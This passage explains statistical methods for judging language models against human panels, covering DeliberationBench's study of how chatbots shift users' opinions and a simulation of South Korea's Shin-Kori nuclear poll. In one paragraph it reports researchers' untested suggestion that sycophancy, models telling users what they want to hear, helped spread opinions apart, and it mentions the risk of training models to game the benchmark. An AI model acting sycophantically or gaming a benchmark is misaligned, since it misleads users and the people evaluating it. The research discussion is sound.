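The basic bootstrap works poorly for distances and correlations because each resampled panel adds more sampling error to that of the original panel. In the example with five equally popular answers, a perfect model's expected distance is 0.08 from a panel of 100 but would be about 0.11 from the resampled panels. The resulting interval would make the model look worse than it is. Analysts can correct for this shift or use the bootstrap for simple gaps, where the extra error averages out.

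### Comparing two models with the same panel

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's own score, because both face the same panel and the same questions. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models answered separate sets of 164 questions, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question on the same set and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence interval for the difference, because noise that affects both models cancels out.

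When a human panel is the standard, the error cancels only partly. Suppose model A estimates support for a proposal at 50% and model B estimates it at 57%. B is closer to the public only if true support is above the midpoint, 53.5%. If 55 of 100 panel members support the proposal, B is closer to the panel, but the panel's interval runs from 45% to 64%, so A could easily be closer to the public.

When two models are compared by how many of a panel's majority verdicts they match, only the questions on which the models take different sides matter. If A matches 16 of 20 verdicts and B matches 13, they might have disagreed on seven questions, with A matching the panel on five and B on two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time, so a three-question lead is very weak evidence that A is better.

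Self-selection does not cancel at all if one model shares the volunteers' leanings. In the earlier example, an evenly split public produced a pool of volunteers with 55.7% support. Model A's 50% is then exactly right about the public, and model B's 57% is seven points too high. These are the chances that a random panel of volunteers will put B ahead:

| Panel size | Chance that the less accurate model wins |
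|---|---|
| 100 | 67% |
| 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A larger panel makes the wrong ranking more likely here, because it measures the volunteers' opinion more precisely. This can also happen across a set of questions if the volunteers consistently lean one way, for example towards more public spending. Comparing the models question by question would then make the wrong winner look even more certain.

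Rankings also become less reliable when researchers try many versions of a model or prompt and report the best. If 20 prompts are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 5.6 points above the mean. Retesting the winning prompt on new questions removes the advantage it got by chance from the first set. But if the same panel answered the new questions, the retest doesn't remove any advantage the prompt got from matching that panel's peculiarities.

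### What a report of agreement should state

Readers can judge a claim of agreement only if the report includes enough detail to separate the model's error from the panel's. It should state:

- the target of the verdict, the acceptance rate, the number of people who dropped out, the number of completers and the effective sample size, with the weights and discussion groups that went into it
- the exact questions, who chose them, how many topics they cover and which ones the researcher left out
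- the model's version and settings, every prompt, the number of runs, and whether the researcher fixed the prompts before seeing the panel's results
- the agreement score with its confidence interval, and whether the interval allows for variation in people, questions and prompts
- the best score that a perfect model could expect with the same panel, and the score of a simple baseline, such as predicting that nobody changes their mind
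- the equivalence margin, the reason for it and whether the researcher fixed it in advance
- for a comparison of models, the difference between them on the same questions, with its own interval
- how large a self-selection bias would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

The central part of such a report can be short for a single question. Suppose 500 people completed a deliberative poll with an effective sample size of 265, and 57% of them supported a proposal. The model's support averaged 58% over the five prompt wordings above. The gap is 1 point, with a 90% interval of about −5 to 7 points after allowing for panel error and variation across prompts. Because that interval includes gaps both within and beyond a 5-point margin, the report should call the result undecided.

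## Language models compared with real deliberative polls

Researchers have compared language models with real deliberative polls in two different ways. Hewitt and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot and checked whether their opinions changed in the same way as those of poll participants. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, replaced the participants with models and checked whether the simulated panel reached the same result as the real one.

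### How DeliberationBench measures influence

DeliberationBench scores the change in users' opinions, not the opinions a model gives. If a model's answers favoured a wealth tax but its users became less keen on one, only the change in the users would count. A good result therefore can't show that a model's own answers match a panel's views.

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person one of 12 policy topics, one of six models, and a conversation about either the topic (75% of people) or travel (25%). Participants rated proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after exchanging messages with the model. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

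The study was meant to capture how models influence people by default. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was to keep their name and maker secret. Participants could edit a ready-made opening message requesting a discussion partner. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4, all from 2025. Their developers have since released newer ones.

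The human standard comes from four polls that Stanford's polling lab ran, three of them under the name America in One Room:

| Poll | American participants | Proposals used | Margin on an average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 (taxes and benefits) | 523 | 9 | ±0.28 |
| Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 | ±0.21 |
| Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 | ±0.27 |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 393 | 36 | ±0.33 |

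The margins are in points on the 0–10 scale. They are based on a standard deviation of 3.3 for individual changes, as in the earlier example, and exclude design effects. More than half of the proposals come from the smallest poll. On the chatbot side, about 255 people discussed each topic. If their changes had a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), the margin on each average would be about ±0.25.

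### The association with the polls

Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for the 29 America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for the 36 from the Meta forum (p = 0.01). It also held within groups of people who shared a party or had similar initial attitudes.

The control group's conversations about travel help to rule out two other explanations. People may move towards the middle of the scale when they answer the same question twice, which would make the changes in both studies look alike. Using a chatbot might also change someone's opinion of chatbots, whatever the conversation is about. Either effect should have appeared in the control group, but Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association there for America in One Room (p = 0.46) or the Meta forum (p = 0.26).

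However, the control group was only a third the size of the group that discussed policy, so its average changes contained about 1.7 times as much random error, and a weak association could easily have gone unnoticed. A significant association in only one group also doesn't prove that the groups differ. Proving that would take a direct test of the difference between the two associations.

If the p-values come from an ordinary correlation test that counts every proposal separately, they correspond to correlations of 0.43 and 0.42. If shifts up and down are also equally common, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that chatbots and polls moved average opinion in the same direction on about 64% of proposals, compared with 50% by chance. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence is broadly desirable, but chatbots and polls would still have moved opinion in opposite directions on about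 36% of proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any large divergence individually, especially one that would benefit the model's maker.

They also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. A model might produce the same shifts as a poll by quite different means, and it might sometimes give people better information than the poll did.

### Why 65 proposals are fewer than 65 tests

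Three of the proposals recommend ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and differ only in whether they apply to local, state or congressional elections. Another four would phase out emissions from coal, oil and natural gas and the use of fossil fuels for electricity. An argument that changes someone's mind about one of these proposals will probably affect their views of the related ones. The same people also rated all the proposals on a topic, so an unusual group of participants can shift several results at once.

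Hewitt and colleagues grouped questions by topic when they tested whether opinions had become more spread out. They don't state how they calculated the p-values for the main associations. If they treated the proposals as independent, the evidence is weaker than those values suggest. For a correlation, the design effect is roughly:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂

where *m* is the number of proposals per topic, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the within-topic correlations of the changes in the polls and after the conversations. Suppose both are 0.5. The Meta forum's 36 proposals cover six topics, so the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, and they are worth about 16 independent ones. The p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.1, and the one for America in One Room would end up at about the same level.

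Neither result would then be convincing alone, but both are in the same direction, and combining them would give a p-value of about 0.02. Under these assumptions the association remains statistically significant, though it is based on much less evidence than 65 separate proposals would provide. Hewitt and colleagues say their code and data are available, so others should be able to repeat the test with whole topics as the unit of analysis.

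### Errors in the polls and in the experiment

Sampling error in the polls probably made a positive result harder to find, because it is unrelated to the error in the chatbot experiment and so attenuates the correlation. Hewitt and colleagues say their correlations are probably too low for this reason, but they don't report a corrected figure. If the true shifts varied between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in the Meta forum and 0.25 after the conversations, correcting for attenuation using the margins above would raise a correlation of 0.42 to about 0.51.

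Self-selection could bias the comparison in either direction. The poll participants had volunteered for a long discussion, and the Prolific users had signed up for paid studies. Prolific's sample was reasonably close to the American population in gender, age and ethnicity, but both groups may be unusually open to new arguments. If the same arguments persuade both groups but not other people, the benchmark will show agreement that does not hold for the general public. If the two groups differ from each other, a model could get a worse score because it talked to a different kind of person.

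The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, and public opinion may have changed since. Someone who had never used a chatbot in 2023 could learn a lot about them at the Meta forum. By the time of the experiment, many people would already have known these things and had less reason to change their minds. A mismatch between the poll and the experiment could mean that the poll is out of date, even if the model's influence is harmless. Hewitt and colleagues chose questions on which they thought little had changed, but they expect many of these questions to need new polls soon.

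Hewitt and colleagues compare their results with the before-and-after change among poll participants, which also includes the effect of anything besides deliberation that changed opinions during the polls. They do not mention subtracting the change in the polls' control groups. The Meta forum had a control group, so a benchmark that isolates the effect of deliberation is possible for at least some of the proposals.

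### Opinions spread out instead of converging

After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by an average of 0.11 points on the America in One Room questions and 0.10 on the Meta forum questions. In the original polls it had fallen by 0.13. From a starting standard deviation of 3, a rise of 0.11 would increase the variance by about 7%, and a fall of 0.13 would reduce it by about 8%.

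Hewitt and colleagues also found that the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered parts of the study.

The contrast may arise because a deliberative poll makes people listen to others who disagree with them, while each chatbot user talks alone with a model. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have played a role, but they did not test this. It is also uncertain whether the conversations caused the increase in spread. Spread increased significantly from before the conversations to after them (p < 0.01), but this change did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

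Average shifts can't reveal this kind of divergence, so a model could match a poll's shifts perfectly while driving its users further apart.

### Small differences between the six models

The six models had very similar effects on opinion. For each topic, Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences between the models across all of the topic's proposals at once. They found a significant difference only for emissions targets (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among 12 tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

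This is not strong evidence that the models are equally persuasive. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models on one proposal has a margin of error of ±0.85 points. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room questions and 1.30 on the Meta forum questions, regardless of direction, so even a large difference between two models could have gone undetected. Showing that the models are equally persuasive would require an equivalence test with many more people.

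Participants rated their conversations with DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. How much people like talking to a model may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions.

### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, stopped construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked for a public verdict on whether to resume. The organisers surveyed 20,006 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part in the deliberation. They sorted these volunteers by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, then drew 500 in proportion to the size of each group. The draw therefore excluded the 70% of those surveyed who had not volunteered, although Participedia describes the panel as a stratified random sample of South Korean citizens.

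Dropout was unusually low. Of the 500 panel members, 478 came to an orientation meeting in September and 471 finished the three-day session in October. 김 (2017), the chair of the committee in charge, reported in *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* that 59.5% of the 471 chose to resume construction and 40.5% chose to halt it. Even if all 29 missing members had preferred to halt it, 56% of the original panel would have supported resuming.

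The committee had decided in advance to recommend the majority's choice if the two options differed by more than the margin of error, which it calculated from the panel's size and the distribution of opinion by sex and age. 김 gives this margin as ±3.6 points. The usual formula gives ±4.4 for a simple random sample of 471, so the committee's method implies that stratification cut the variance by about a third. That is much more than Benadè and colleagues achieved with hand-made strata in American surveys, although quotas on initial opinion can reduce variance more than demographic ones.

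The committee compared this margin with the 19-point gap between the two options. Strictly, the margin for the gap is twice as large, because each vote that switches sides changes the gap by two votes. But 19 points is well outside ±7.2, and also outside the ±8.9 given by the usual formula, so the result was clear as far as sampling error goes.

Although the panel supported the two reactors, 53.2% of members wanted national policy to reduce nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted to maintain it and 9.7% to expand it. A model that inferred general support for nuclear power from the reactor result would get the policy result wrong.

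### Simulating the panel

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the poll with six models. For each model, they created 498 agents, each a copy of the model prompted to answer as a particular person. Each prompt included the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. As a group, these respondents matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, but the prompts did not include their initial opinions.

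The agents first chose between resuming and halting construction. They then received short summaries of both sides' arguments and chose again. Finally, they discussed the question in 83 groups of six, with three turns each, and gave a last answer. In a separate condition, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The table shows the percentage that chose to resume construction, leaving out anyone who did not choose a side:

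| | At the start | After the briefing | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

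The panel's final figure here is 59.2% instead of the official 59.5%, apparently because it comes from a question that let members reserve judgment. Only 3.3% did so at the end, compared with 35.8% at the start. The share supporting resumption was therefore stable among members who chose a side, but support for both options grew as a proportion of all members, from about 37% to 57% for resuming and from about 28% to 39% for halting.

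All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's verdict. GPT-4.1-mini came closest, with a final share of 49.1%, which was 10.1 points too low. Assuming that the panel's initial split would not change would have been off by 2.2 points, and tossing a coin for every member by about nine.

The models did much better at identifying which groups were more supportive. Jang and colleagues compared groups by sex, age, region and party wherever their real support differed by more than five points, and the models ordered between 17 and 21 of the 21 pairs correctly. But their estimates for individual groups were off by 10 to 32 points on average, so a score based only on order would have made the simulation look far more accurate than it was.

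### Matches that depend on the panel's size

Jang and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each gap between a model and the panel by resampling the simulated discussion groups and redrawing the panel's answers with a sample size of 471. Claude-Haiku-5.5's starting share of 51.4% was not significantly different from the panel's 57.0%. But the interval for the gap ran from −11.6 to +0.3 points, so the result was also compatible with the model being more than 11 points too low.

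When they repeated the initial survey for the monologue condition, the same model's share was 51.2%. This 0.2-point change turned the match into a significant difference, with an interval from −11.6 to −0.2. In the same run, GPT-6-luna's share after the briefing was 68.1% instead of 63.3%, and its match also disappeared.

The intervals for the starting shares are also too narrow. More than a third of the panel had not yet chosen a side, so the 57.0% is based on about 302 people instead of 471. This widens the panel's margin from ±4.5 to about ±5.6 points. With that correction, the interval for Claude-Haiku-5.5's second run would extend to about +0.8, and its starting share would be statistically indistinguishable from the panel's in both runs. The result would change only because the human sample is smaller than assumed.

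A smaller panel would have produced many more such matches. With only 40 members choosing a side, the margin of error on each gap between a model's share and the panel's would have been about 16 points. Four of the models' six starting shares and three of their six final shares would then not have differed significantly from the panel's, even though all six models ended with a majority on the opposite side from the panel's.

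Sampling error can't explain the largest gaps. At the start, DeepSeek-V4.1 was 28 points below the panel and Qwen-3.8-flash was 32 points above it. Both gaps are at least five times the panel's margin of error with 302 people, and a panel of 40 would have been enough to detect them.

Most of the final gaps would still be clear under a much more cautious calculation. If the choice of experts and briefings added a standard deviation of 5 points to the real poll's results (the invented figure from the earlier section on confidence intervals), the margin on the final gaps would be roughly 11 to 13 points. GPT-4.1-mini's 10.1-point gap would fall within that margin, but the other five gaps, which range from 14 to 29 points, would exceed it.

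### Reaching the right figure in the wrong direction

After the briefing, GPT-6-luna's support was 63.3% and Qwen-3.8-flash's was 61.4%, both statistically indistinguishable from the panel's 59.3%. But the panel's support had risen by 2.3 points, while GPT-6-luna's had fallen by 6.2 and Qwen-3.8-flash's by 27.6. Both models had started above the panel and happened to be near its figure as their support fell. It fell further, to 45.0% and 43.0%, after the discussion.

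A researcher who had only the post-briefing results would have reported that two of the six models reproduced the panel's opinion. Researchers can catch this mistake because the poll repeated its questionnaire. If an assembly publishes only a final vote, a similar coincidence could easily go unnoticed.

Jang and colleagues also tried telling each agent which side its real counterpart had initially chosen. This raised the final shares to between 43.2% and 53.8%, and for GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini the difference from the panel was no longer significant. But where the real person's answer differed from the agent's own answer after the briefing, 88% to 100% of agents ended on the side they had been told. So the improvement comes mostly from copying human answers into the simulation, and the panel's initial answers alone would have given a better estimate.

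### What the simulated discussion contributed

Agents that gave monologues without seeing one another's arguments ended with much the same answers as agents that held discussions. The difference was at most 9 points in any model. Between 14% and 35% of the agents in discussions gave a different answer at the end than after the briefing, so a researcher who looked only at the discussions might have concluded that the agents were persuading one another.

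In a further test, Jang and colleagues gave each agent a statement against its current position and varied only the stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the prompt presented the statement as the agent's own last contribution, 75% when it named no source, 34% when it named an expert and 18% when it named another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the prompt named another participant than when it named no source, which makes the models a poor basis for simulating a format in which members are supposed to learn from one another.

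The simulation was also much simpler than the real event. Panel members had weeks to study and then three days with expert presentations, question sessions and moderators, while the agents got two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. These summaries lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, and other summaries might have had a different effect. The final gaps therefore reflect both model errors and differences between the two programmes. The starting gaps avoid this problem because neither the panel nor the agents had received any briefing.

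Published verdicts are also a flawed test because models may already know them. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers then repeated the simulation without the date and with invented names for the reactors and nearby places. Three models ended further from the panel than before, and none came more than 2 points closer, so knowledge of the outcome does not explain why the models' results differed from the panel's.

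It may, however, have made some of them look better at the start. With the invented names, initial support for resuming fell by 4 to 26 points in five of the six models. In Claude-Haiku-5.5, the only model whose starting share had matched the panel's, support fell from 51.4% to 34.1%. The real names may have led the models to draw on the panel's decision, or they may have carried other associations that the invented ones lacked.
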